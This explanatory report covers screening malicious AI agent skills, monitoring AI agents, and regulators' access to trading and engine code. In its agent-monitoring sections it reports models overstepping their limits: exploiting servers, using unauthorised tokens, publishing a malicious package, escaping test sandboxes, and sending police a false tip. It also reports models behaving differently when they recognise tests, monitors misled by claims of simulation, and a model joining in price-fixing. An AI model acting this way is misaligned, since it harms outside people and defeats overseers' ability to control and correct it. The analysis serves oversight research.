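It is unclear which ranking a marketplace should trust. The real skills reflect a few recent campaigns, and attackers can change tactics. Guo and colleagues also began their search for real examples with public security reports. Antivirus companies read those reports too, which may have helped VirusTotal. The AI-written skills cover 108 combinations of method and aim in roughly equal numbers, a mixture no actual marketplace has. They are more useful for finding the kinds of attack a scanner misses. AI-Infra-Guard, for instance, caught 99.2% of attacks in code but only 74.8% of attacks through instructions.

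Guo and colleagues also paired older tools, one made for software packages and one for attacks on chatbots. Counting a skill as malicious if either tool flagged it could catch every malicious skill, but one such pair also flagged every harmless one. Requiring both tools to flag a skill either missed nearly all the malicious skills or still flagged most harmless ones. Neither tool checks whether a skill's code suits its instructions, so combining their results cannot show this.

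### What running adds

In *AgentTrap*, Zhuang, Xing and colleagues (2026) scanned 91 malicious skill packages and then had agents use them for ordinary tasks. VirusTotal flagged none of the packages, and the best earlier scanner flagged 50. The researchers' own language-model scanner flagged 80, but it also wrongly flagged two of 50 harmless packages.

The outcome depended on the agent. With only basic tools, Kimi K2.6 carried out 75 of the 91 attacks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 17. When Sonnet ran inside Claude Code, it carried out 33 and blocked 56, because more of its runs reached the harmful part of the skill. Newer models may do better, but a supervisor who tests a skill with a cautious agent may still see a clean trace, even if the skill would steal from people who use a different agent.

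In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of the two kinds of evidence. They gave the same AI system different information about 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills.

| Information supplied | Recall | False alarms (of 60) | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill's contents | 68% | 21 | 0.70 |
| Contents and static warnings | 35% | 3 | 0.50 |
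| Contents and test-run evidence | 79% | 5 | 0.85 |
| All three | 85% | 5 | 0.89 |

Evidence from test runs raised recall and reduced false alarms. Static warnings on their own made the system flag so few add-ons that its recall halved, but they helped slightly when combined with evidence from a run.

The comparison seems to clearly favour running skills, but it was uneven. The static warnings came from general rules for finding malware and backdoors, not rules designed for skills. The test-run evidence came partly from Claude Opus 4.8, a capable model that read each skill, tried the safe parts and noted which steps it had refused to carry out. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from Opus reading the skills rather than running them. The researchers did not test how much Opus would have contributed by reading alone.

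### False alarms in a real marketplace

About half of the skills in the MalSkillBench collection were malicious. Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or one in 627. If scanners had the same error rates in a marketplace like theirs as on the benchmark, a much larger share of their alerts would be false.

For Sentry, the calculation is:

- true alarms: 157 × 98.4% ≈ 154
- false alarms: 98,223 × (937 / 4,000) ≈ 23,000

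| | Sentry | VirusTotal |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills flagged | 154 | 34 |
| Malicious skills missed | 3 | 123 |
| Harmless skills flagged | about 23,000 | 98 |
| Precision in this marketplace | 0.7% | 26% |
| Precision in the benchmark | 80.5% | 99.5% |

A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each of Sentry's alarms would need nearly 4,000 hours, or about two years, to check them all. The same reviewer could check VirusTotal's alarms in three days, but most of the malicious skills would stay in the marketplace.

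These totals are only illustrative, because error rates measured on one collection of skills may not hold for another. For example, Cisco's scanner, run without its language model, caught 36% of malicious skills in MalSkillBench and wrongly flagged about 10% of harmless ones. In the test by Truong-Le and colleagues, it caught 91% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 55% of harmless ones. The two tests used different skills, and may also have used different scanner versions and thresholds.

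The harmless skills in the benchmark are also unusual because they are popular. Popular skills tend to do more, and Pandey and colleagues found that risky exposure increased with popularity in both marketplaces. Sentry might raise fewer false alarms in a marketplace full of simple writing guides. VirusTotal's four false alarms may understate how often it wrongly flags harmless skills. ClawHub uses VirusTotal to screen skills, as Wang and colleagues note, so skills that VirusTotal would wrongly flag may have been less likely to get into the harmless set.

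VirusTotal's recall is just as uncertain. If it detected 88% of the malicious skills, as it did with the real examples, it would find 138 of the 157, and its precision would rise to 58%.

The base rate could also be wrong. Wang and colleagues scanned 150,108 skills from seven registries and confirmed that 400 (0.27%) were malicious. Their figure is a minimum too, since they reviewed only the 620 skills their system had flagged. Pandey and colleagues rated 5.4% of their listings suspicious or malicious, but that includes unconfirmed cases and openly published attack tools. Even if 5.4% of skills were malicious, Sentry's precision would be only about 19%.

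Whatever the exact rates, malicious skills are so rare that a scanner must flag very few harmless ones for most of its alarms to be right. At one in 627, even a scanner that caught every malicious skill would have to flag fewer than about one harmless skill in 600, and Sentry flagged nearly one in four.

### Choosing what to run

A marketplace can reduce alarms by adding a second check. *SkillsMetric* proposes a scanner that handles over 100 skills a second, followed by a language model that reads about one a second. The model examines only the roughly 2% of skills that the scanner cannot classify confidently, and a sandbox contains the harm from any bad skills that get through. At those speeds, the scanner would need about 16 minutes for Liu and colleagues' collection, whereas the language model would need 27 hours to read everything.

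In a funnel like the one Liu and colleagues used, the second check examines only what the first has flagged, whereas with Windows malware it examines what the first has let through. If the funnel's first check has recall *r*₁ and the second catches a share *r*₂ of the malicious skills that reach it, the funnel's recall is *r*₁ × *r*₂, which cannot exceed *r*₁.

The number of false alarms falls in the same way. If Sentry's alarms were passed to the full system that Truong-Le and colleagues tested, which had a recall of 85% and wrongly flagged five of 60 harmless skills, that system would keep about 131 of the 154 true alarms and about 1,900 of the 23,000 false ones. Precision would rise from 0.7% to about 6%, but people would still have to examine roughly 2,000 skills. The real result would probably be worse, because harmless skills that confuse one detector may well confuse another.

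Running every skill may be more practical than the funnel suggests. At 60 seconds each, 98,380 test runs would take 68 days one after another, but just over a day with 64 running at once (ignoring the time and cost of the AI models). People's time to review alarms is scarcer than computing time. In Pandey and colleagues' data, test runs flagged about one in 180 of the listings where static analysis had found no threat. At that rate, running the 94,093 skills that Liu and colleagues set aside would have produced about 500 more alarms, and nobody knows how many would have been correct.

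A marketplace would also have to repeat the work. Of the 2,871 listings that relied on outside software packages, 2,830 had at least one with no fixed version, so the code a user installs can change while the skill stays the same. Attackers also change the skills themselves. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a campaign, found by the security company Zenity Labs, in which attackers copied existing skills and only later added code to steal credentials. One family of malicious skills had 1.7 million downloads.

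## Can misbehaving AI agents be caught by watching what they do?

Yes, but in the best-documented cases people caught the agents only afterwards. Logs have recorded AI agents breaking into real companies' computers and sending false information to the police, sometimes months before anyone read the entries. Monitors that check each action before it takes effect could have stopped most of these incidents. Other kinds of harm do not show in any single agent's record.

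### What an agent leaves to observe

An online shop's refund agent produces several kinds of evidence when it handles an email:

| Evidence | Example | What it may not show |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | A reply telling the customer that a refund is on its way | Whether the agent paid it |
| Tool calls | A request to the refund tool for $40 | Why the model made the request |
| Stated reasoning | A note that the photograph shows a broken kettle | Anything the model did not write down |
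| Payments | $40 leaving the shop's account | Whether the customer was entitled to it |
| Changes in outside systems | A supplier's database listing the kettle as returned | Which person or program made the change |

Many models write stated reasoning for themselves before they act, often called the chain of thought. This reasoning, the messages and the tool calls make up the transcript, which is an agent's trace. Payments and outside changes help check the transcript. If the agent told the customer it had sent the money but no money left the account, something has gone wrong, even though the message looks fine.

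### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, argue that governing agents requires information about where, why, how and by whom people use them. They assess three measures for getting it:

- Agent identifiers indicate whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction, and which one. For example, an agent's request to a website could carry an ID.
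- Real-time monitoring analyses an agent's activity as it happens.
- Activity logs keep a record of that activity for later.

Chan and colleagues concentrate on agents in use because a test before release cannot account for what people do with an agent afterwards. Users may retrain the model, connect it to new tools or write software that makes it better at pursuing goals. Chan and colleagues want more research before anyone adopts the measures, partly because the measures could put privacy at risk and give power to whoever runs them.

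An agent may also start other agents to do parts of its work. To stop the harm, a supervisor may then have to stop all of them. In 2024, Chan and colleagues knew of no way to tell when one agent had created another.

AI companies have since built a good deal of monitoring and logging for their own agents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape from a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Other monitors check transcripts afterwards, and by August 2026 Anthropic had extended these to most of its internal use of agents. Its internal services must also now verify one another's identity before they communicate, but this does not help an outside website identify its users.

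### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026 the Philadelphia police received an anonymous message about an unsolved murder through a public website. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's AI models, had made up the message. It began, "I may have information regarding this case", and described seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the web page, although the page contained no description of the killer.

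Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions ruled out logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying things and sending anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. The model left the name and contact fields empty and sent the tip.

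ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) gives the dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 July, 11:27 p.m. | The model submits the tip |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes a report |

Anthropic's own report dates the notification to 8 October. The company took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable". The tip did little harm because the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to detectives.

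The police and Anthropic both had a record of the false tip from the night Claude submitted it. The police had its text and time of submission, but nothing in the form identified the sender as an AI model. Anthropic had a record of the model's run but had not found the tip in it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic contacted them, and that they then found it in the website's records.

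An identifier on the submission, naming Anthropic and the particular run, could have connected the two records. The website could then have refused the submission or sent an automatic complaint that night. Better police monitoring would not have achieved this, because the police could have read every tip as it arrived and still not known whom to call. But someone who wants an agent to deceive the police will leave the identifier off, so identifiers are most useful for accidents by companies that are trying to behave well.

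### The rest of Anthropic's October report

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company sorted them into four groups: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data that required a fee or an access token (a digital key), and using link-shortening services to bypass limits on a web-fetching tool.

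In one case described in Bot Mutiny, Claude Mythos Preview needed a scientific tool on a university's website and could not reach it. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file, used it to get the script's own code, and exploited a flaw in that code to run commands on the server. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind the map. The same model took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and searched the agency's database without paying the fee. It did this while helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project, so the problem was not confined to tests.

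Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning the model works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. The exception is the false tip, which the model seems to have produced as sample text for an example task, with no aim of misleading anyone.

Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the cases to be minimal and said that, to its knowledge, none involved customer data. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies, so Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. When Anthropic tried new blocking tools on the recorded actions, they stopped every case in the report.

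Other developers have had similar trouble. Fortune mentions six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. Bot Mutiny, citing The Verge, describes a test in May in which Google's Gemini model guessed its way into the websites of three real companies. Google says the model stopped each time. The company did not disclose the incident until the Wall Street Journal approached it, so the public record of such cases depends on what companies choose to report as well as what they detect.

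### Searching 481 million transcripts

More serious incidents had become known that summer. In an assessment published on 9 September 2026, Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. All four began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice computer and retrieve secret data. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but an outside company had misconfigured the test environment and left the connection open.

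Anthropic found the first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the AI-driven search it used to find the relevant runs missed a set of them. Staff came across those runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside organisation that was going to investigate. The missed runs included a fourth incident, a break-in from January, so the evidence had been in the log for about seven months.

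The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It worked in two stages:

1. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%).
2. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million.

The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. They involved seven runs, or one for every 69 million transcripts searched. A person who spent a minute on each of the 9.2 million transcripts would need more than 75 working years, so only software can do most of the reading at this scale.

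Less serious cases, including the false tip, emerged within weeks, so the result does not show that the other transcripts were clean. The search's recall is also unknown, although the search did find all four known incidents again, which is reassuring.

These failures happened partly because Anthropic had been monitoring other things. It was already checking its internal coding agents, but for most evaluations it ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts, as it acknowledged in August. Sampling can catch common faults but is likely to miss rare ones. If a company reviews a random 1% of its transcripts, it has a 1% chance of reviewing the single run that sent a false tip and about a 7% chance of reviewing at least one of seven serious runs.

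Some figures are available for more routine misconduct. A summary by hugobowne, *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, gives the rates that Anthropic's offline monitoring found for Claude Mythos Preview, as shares of completions (single outputs from the model):

| Behaviour | Share of completions | Most there could be in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Getting around a restriction | under 0.01% | 100 |
| Expanding a sub-agent's permissions | under 0.01% | 100 |
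| Clear dishonesty | under 0.0002% | 2 |
| Unauthorised transfer of data | under 0.0002% | 2 |

These rates include only what the monitoring picked up, so the true rates could be higher. When misbehaviour is this rare, even a monitor that seldom flags harmless completions can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100 completions in a million get around a restriction, and that a monitor flags all of them along with one in every 1,000 harmless completions. It would raise about 1,100 alarms, and only about 9% would be correct.

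### Which monitors would have worked?

Anthropic tried several kinds of monitor on the three incidents it had studied in depth:

| Monitor | When it acts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New live monitors | Before an action | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| Cybersecurity classifiers supplied with Claude Fable 5 | During the run | Would have blocked all three |
| Classifiers for Claude Code's automatic mode | Before an action | Would have blocked two |
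| New offline monitors that read the model's reasoning | After the run | Caught two and missed one |

The second and third of these protect customer products. The models in the incidents ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is normal when a company measures what a model can do, so an ordinary customer's agent would have had more protection.

The results for the new monitors are probably optimistic because Anthropic built them after learning about incidents of this kind. A test on only harmful transcripts also cannot measure false alarms.

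The offline monitors missed the worst incident. Claude Mythos 5 set out to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository most people use to install Python software. Registering required an email address, which in turn required a phone number, so the model tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number. When this failed, it found a free disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. It published three versions of the package, which 15 real systems installed. It then used credentials that one of these systems had leaked to get into a security company's database.

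Throughout the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. The offline monitor accepted this and concluded that nobody was being harmed.

Human investigators had made much the same mistake. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as simulated. By September it had decided it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models said they believed. It had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript with stronger hints that the systems were real, and the model mostly carried on as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

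In another experiment, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each tool call on its own, without the earlier reasoning, and the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. A possible remedy is therefore to use one monitor that reads the reasoning and another that reads only the actions and their results. The reasoning is still useful because it can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. But it can become less informative if training rewards a model for how its reasoning looks, since the model may learn to hide what it is thinking. Anthropic tries to avoid such training but found that a fraction of its runs had accidentally included some.

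### What human overseers watch

An agent's user is often the first person in a position to notice that it is misbehaving. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of whom used agents every day. The developers set limits before an agent started, worked out a plan with it, watched it work and reviewed the result.

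Code written by agents was difficult to review, so some developers took shortcuts, such as assuming a program was correct if it passed its tests. That is a reasonable way to save time, but Dhanorkar and colleagues cite research on agents' repairs that passed the tests and still did not work. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as the researchers did, and all 17 were keen users of agents. People with less experience would probably find oversight harder.

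Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who develop software and surveyed another 115. They learned about an agent's behaviour mostly from what they could review, such as its output, file changes, logs and stated reasoning. They were much less sure what it did with their data. They were generally comfortable approving limited, low-risk actions and more reluctant to allow destructive ones or access to sensitive data.

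People may approve an agent's actions without considering them. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved actions one at a time, some relied on an AI reviewer, and some wrote their own rules in advance. The rules blocked less overreach (actions beyond what the agent should have done) than either other method. A person had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions as they came up.

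Tiredness may be part of the explanation. Research on browser warnings found that people pay less attention to a warning the more often it appears, and Salerno and colleagues caution that someone who keeps pressing "approve" may be tired rather than satisfied. An agent that treats 50 approvals in a row as evidence of a lasting preference could gain permission for something its user never thought about.

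Professional reviewers can also wrongly dismiss a monitor's warnings. Anthropic uses automated monitors to check the practice tasks on which it trains its models, because a task that rewards cheating can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in use too long.

Reviewing every request by hand would take too many people. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each request and took no breaks could handle 2,880 in an eight-hour day. If a million agents each made 20 requests a day, a supervisor would need nearly 7,000 reviewers.

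### When an agent recognises a test

Models can often tell when they are in a test, which makes it harder for a supervisor to avoid much of this work by watching agents in a sandbox and releasing only those that behave well.

Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that later sent the false tip, in October 2025. It left out the full results of tests in which the model could commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. The company explained, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that the model often wrote in all three scenarios that it was being tested. Anthropic suspected that the model also recognised the tests when it did not mention them, and so did not trust the results as a guide to real situations.

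Recognising a test also seems to change how a model behaves. According to Upstox, Claude Opus 4.6 generally complied more with safety expectations once it suspected a test, and Anthropic described the effect as moderate. If a model recognised nine tests in ten and behaved perfectly in those, but behaved in the rest as it does in real use, its rate of misconduct in tests would be a tenth of its rate in real use.

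The error can also run the other way. The models in the capture-the-flag incidents took harmful actions while claiming that the real internet was a simulation, so a model that believes it is in an exercise may behave worse than it otherwise would. Anthropic later rebuilt the situation as an actual simulation:

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | about 80% |
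| Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 | about 30% |

The two newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the figures are weak evidence of how often they would harm a real company. The figures are still good evidence that the newer models behave better in this simulation.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had not shown that a model might behave this badly. The company had never run a test that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added one, but concedes that other gaps in its testing probably remain.

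Connecting a sandbox to the real internet makes a test more realistic, but it also lets the program do real harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a capture-the-flag hacking exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%, and it applies only to a hacking exercise with the model's usual safeguards switched off.

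The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests, and Anthropic has cut its own evaluations off from the internet. Both are sensible decisions that make testing safer, but they also make it less like real use, so monitoring after release becomes more important.

### Delay and irreversible harm

The usual complaint about monitoring, that it comes too late, is less serious for long attacks. The seven runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an OpenAI test agent that escaped onto the internet through a previously unknown flaw and spent five days breaking into outside computers, apparently to find the answers to its test at the AI company Hugging Face. A monitor that took ten minutes to raise an alarm could have interrupted any of these attacks if it had recognised the attack and somebody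 had responded.

The false tip was different because a single click completed it. Some steps within the longer attacks were similar. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target of its exercise because the two had the same name, then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An alarm can't recover data that has already left a company. As with a theft completed in one blockchain transaction, monitoring after the event can explain the loss but not prevent it.

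A monitor should check irreversible actions before they happen, as Anthropic's live classifier does. If the classifier's result is uncertain, it could hold the action for a person to approve. This is practical only if such cases are rare. If the million agents in the earlier calculation needed approval for 1% of their requests, 70 reviewers could handle them instead of 7,000, and each reviewer would have more reason to take a request seriously. The other 99% would depend on automatic checks and on limits built into the agents' tools.

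### Private information in the logs

A complete log of a refund agent's work includes customers' names, addresses and complaints. The log of an agent that manages somebody's email would be far more intimate. Chan and colleagues note that a company running an agent may choose not to store its inputs, out of respect for users' privacy. An investigator then has less evidence if something goes wrong.

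A supervisor can record only part of what an agent does. Chan and colleagues compare versions of each measure that differ in how intrusive and how informative they are. For example, the shop could keep the refund agent's tool calls and discard the text of its emails. A supervisor could still spot a run of unusual payments in that log, but not a rude reply or a lie about the returns policy. In the Philadelphia case, an entry recording only that a test agent had submitted a form to a police website would have been enough to make someone look more closely.

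### Actions that look legitimate

Many harmful actions look ordinary when a monitor examines them one at a time. Members of the public send tips to the police every day. Claude Mythos 5 used valid access tokens when it queried the property map's server, so the requests gave little reason for suspicion. The context made these actions wrong, because the model had witnessed nothing in Philadelphia and nobody had given it permission to use the tokens.

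A monitor can take context into account only if it has information about what the agent is supposed to be doing. In the four capture-the-flag incidents, the instructions did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. Anthropic now asks outside testers to state the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries in every prompt, and to give the monitor the same information. It also recommends writing boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"), because a description may be false.

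Clear instructions seem to help some agents as well as their monitors. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 transcript with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. But a list of prohibitions can miss actions its author didn't foresee. Haiku's instructions ruled out five kinds of action, but they didn't rule out sending a form to the police.

### Harm that appears only across many agents

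Sometimes agents cause harm through their interactions even though each one stays within its instructions. Chan and colleagues cite the 2010 flash crash, in which automated trading programs reacted to one another in a destabilising loop. They also warn that agents built on the same AI model may fail in the same way at the same time.

Some simple arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose that 10,000 agents each buy or sell $1,000 of a share, with equal probability. If they decide independently, most of the trades cancel out. If their decisions are correlated, fewer of them do. For *N* agents that each trade an amount *s*, where ρ is the correlation between any two agents' decisions (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are always the same), the typical size of the net trade is:

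*s* × √(*N* × (1 + (*N* − 1) × ρ))

| Correlation (ρ) | Typical net trade by 10,000 agents |
|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 |
| 0.01 | about $1 million |
| 0.1 | about $3.2 million |
| 1 | $10 million |

A correlation of 0.01 between agents' trades is too small to notice in any pair, yet it makes the group's effect on the market ten times as large. Each agent still makes one $1,000 trade, so a monitor that checks one log at a time would find nothing unusual. To detect this, a supervisor would have to add up all the agents' trades minute by minute. Correlation is a realistic concern because most leading agents rely on models from the same few companies.

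Collusion presents a similar problem, because one seller's price may look reasonable on its own. An investigator would need to compare it with rivals' prices and know whether the sellers' agents had been in contact. Anthropic reports that in a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical. None of Anthropic's four incidents involved coordination between agents, so they don't show how well its monitors would detect it.

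In the earlier example of a scheduling assistant that reveals why its user is busy, a supervisor would need to compare only two runs of one assistant. Comparing the logs of thousands of agents with different owners would be much harder, and the harm might be much less distinct.

Unfair hiring is an example of harm that builds up slowly. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that reads applications, conducts interviews and makes the final decision. Suppose it invites 50% of applicants from one group to interview, but only 45% of equally qualified applicants from another. No single rejection would look wrong. An investigator would need about 1,600 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this gap with a standard statistical test. An employer with 100 applicants a year would need decades to collect that much evidence, but 50 such employers could collect it within a year by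 pooling their logs.

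## Who can obtain the code, and who can see the behaviour?

A program's maker usually holds the code, and whoever runs the program usually holds the records of what it does. Everyone else, including most regulators, has to ask for the code or records, demand them by law, or gather evidence some other way. Smart contracts are an exception because their bytecode and transactions are public. Supervisors have therefore often chosen a method based on what they could obtain, and the same is likely to happen with AI agents.

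### The CFTC's attempt to read trading code

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures markets, where people agree today on the price of something they will exchange later, such as wheat. In *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015), the CFTC estimated that automated systems took part in over 60% of futures trading by volume in roughly the two years to October 2014.

The same document proposed new rules for firms that use such systems. Selig, who co-wrote a legal summary of them, lists limits on the size and frequency of orders, compulsory tests before an algorithm goes into use, and real-time monitoring. The most controversial clause would have required every firm to keep all its source code in a repository and show it to the CFTC or the Department of Justice on request, as WilmerHale's *CFTC Proposes Regulations for Automated Trading* (2015) explains. At the time,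 the government needed a subpoena, a legal demand that the recipient can challenge.

A trading firm's code contains its strategy, which a rival who read the code could copy or trade against. Arguing the trading firms' case in *A “Source” of Serious Concern*, Harts said the CFTC could not keep such code safe, especially because its staff could take it off the premises and show it to outside consultants. He asked how a small financial regulator could protect the code when the National Security Agency could not protect its own secret budget. DTN's *CFTC Proposes Automated Trading Rule* (2015) quotes CFTC commissioner Christopher Giancarlo, who knew of no other industry where the government had "such easy access to a firm's intellectual property". According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Cancels and Replaces Proposed Regulation AT*, the agency had received more than 160 comments by 2017, most of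 them hostile.

In November 2016 the commissioners voted 2–1 for a revised version. FIA (2016), the futures industry's trade association, reported that the revision exempted firms below a minimum trading volume from registering. To get the code, CFTC staff would now need a majority vote of the commissioners, and would then issue a "special call", a kind of order the agency already used to collect market data. Crowell & Moring's *Flash Crash Fears Subvert Trade Secret Protection of Source Code* (2016) describes this as making code available for routine market surveillance.

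| | Subpoena | 2015 proposal | 2016 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioners must vote first | Yes | No | Yes |
| Firm can challenge what it hands over, and when | Yes | No | No |

Giancarlo, who cast the vote against, pointed out in *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo* (2016) that a subpoena also needed a vote, so the special call would be no faster. The main difference was that the firm lost its chance to object. The revision did not stop the surveillance staff from passing code to the enforcement staff, who would otherwise have needed a subpoena to see it.

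He worried about security because hackers had recently stolen 21.5 million personnel records from another federal agency, and an attack had crashed the CFTC's own servers a few hours after firms learned that the revision was going ahead. He suggested that the CFTC read code only at the firm's offices or on computers with no internet connection, and return it afterwards. The revision included none of these protections.

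Some firms also trade with software from an outside supplier. The revision made these firms responsible for handing over the supplier's code, even though they did not control it and suppliers had already said they would not release it. Any regulator that asks a business for the inner workings of a rented AI model will face the same problem.

The commissioners dropped the whole plan in June 2020. According to FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020), they voted 3–2 to withdraw it and 4–1 for a replacement, three general principles for exchanges on protecting their markets from disruption by electronic trading. The chairman, Heath Tarbert, thought the old plan too prescriptive to keep up with changing technology. Rosen (2020) reported in *CFTC approves electronic trading and bankruptcy rulemakings in year's final open meeting* that the new principles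 became final that December. Davis Polk's *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal* adds that the agency indicated it would not demand source code without a subpoena.

Giancarlo never disputed that the CFTC should be able to read the code of a firm it suspected of misconduct. But a regulator that can get code only on suspicion can use it to explain a crash but can't check every firm's programs beforehand. Routine access might not have prevented many crashes, because trading programs react to one another and no single firm's code shows how the others will respond.

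### Labels on orders in Europe

The European Union chose to regulate what trading programs do. Its main law on financial markets, MiFID II, has applied since January 2018. It requires firms to test their algorithms before using them, and exchanges to provide somewhere to test them. Firms must also label each order that an algorithm generates, so that the exchange can identify the algorithm and who was responsible for it. A regulator can ask a firm to describe its strategies, the limits on its systems and the tests it has run.

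Suppose an exchange receives 5,000 orders for wheat in one second and the sender cancels nearly all of them. The exchange would know which firm sent the orders, but that firm might run dozens of programs. If the orders carry labels, an investigator can trace them to one program and one responsible person. The investigator can then ask the firm to switch the program off while it explains, without requiring it to hand over any code. Identifiers for AI agents would serve much the same purpose.

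The label does not show why the program behaved as it did, and the firm does most of the testing itself. A regulator that suspected deliberate manipulation might still want the code. But it would know which program was involved, so it could request that program's code instead of a copy of everything the firm has written.

### How outsiders caught Volkswagen

The best-known case of software being used to cheat a regulator was uncovered without anyone reading the code. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to find out whether modern diesel cars were as clean on the road as in official tests. The engineers fitted three cars with portable equipment and drove them around California. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the project's funding at about $69,000.

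Official tests take place in a laboratory, where the car stays still and its wheels turn on rollers. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, compared laboratory and road results for nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases:

| Car | In the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| A | About half the US limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
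| B | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Not tested | Within the limit, except about 10 times over it on hills |

Cars A and B were Volkswagens, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). An engine normally pollutes most when it starts cold. Only the laboratory test included a cold start, so emissions should have been lower on the road. The engineers had also checked the cars' computers for faults and found none.

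Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating, and they warned against drawing conclusions about cars other than the three their results covered. But ICCT passed the findings to the regulators in California and Washington, who had the power to demand explanations. In September 2015, 16 months after the report, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of cheating. Scientific American reported that the company had admitted that 11 million vehicles worldwide had the software. About 590,000 of the affected cars were in the United States, according to ICCT's *Real-world versus type-approval NOx and CO2 emissions from diesel cars in Europe* (2017).

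The road tests could not show how the cars recognised a laboratory. That took code inspection. In 2017 Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, worked out the method from the compiled software in the engine's control computer and from technical documents:

1. When the engine started, the software checked that temperatures and air pressure were within certain ranges. They nearly always were, so it assumed that a test had begun.
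2. It then tracked how far the car had travelled and compared this, moment by moment, with stored curves for the official tests.
3. Once the car had strayed from every curve, the software ruled out a test and switched to settings that could produce more pollution.

The software treated every drive as a test until something ruled that out. Mistaking an ordinary drive for a test did Volkswagen little harm, whereas the opposite mistake could have exposed the company. Some versions from December 2014, when California's regulator was already investigating, also checked whether the driver had turned the steering wheel by more than 20 degrees, which rarely happens in a test on rollers.

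After Contag and colleagues understood the mechanism, they built a tool that searches engine software for this kind of comparison between distance and time. They tried it on 963 versions. It managed to analyse 924 and found the mechanism in 406 (44%). In 333 of those, at least one of the stored curves was active. Each analysis took 105 seconds on average, so a single computer could have analysed all 924 in about 27 hours. The researchers estimate that testing one car on rollers takes at least a hundred times as long as analysing one version.

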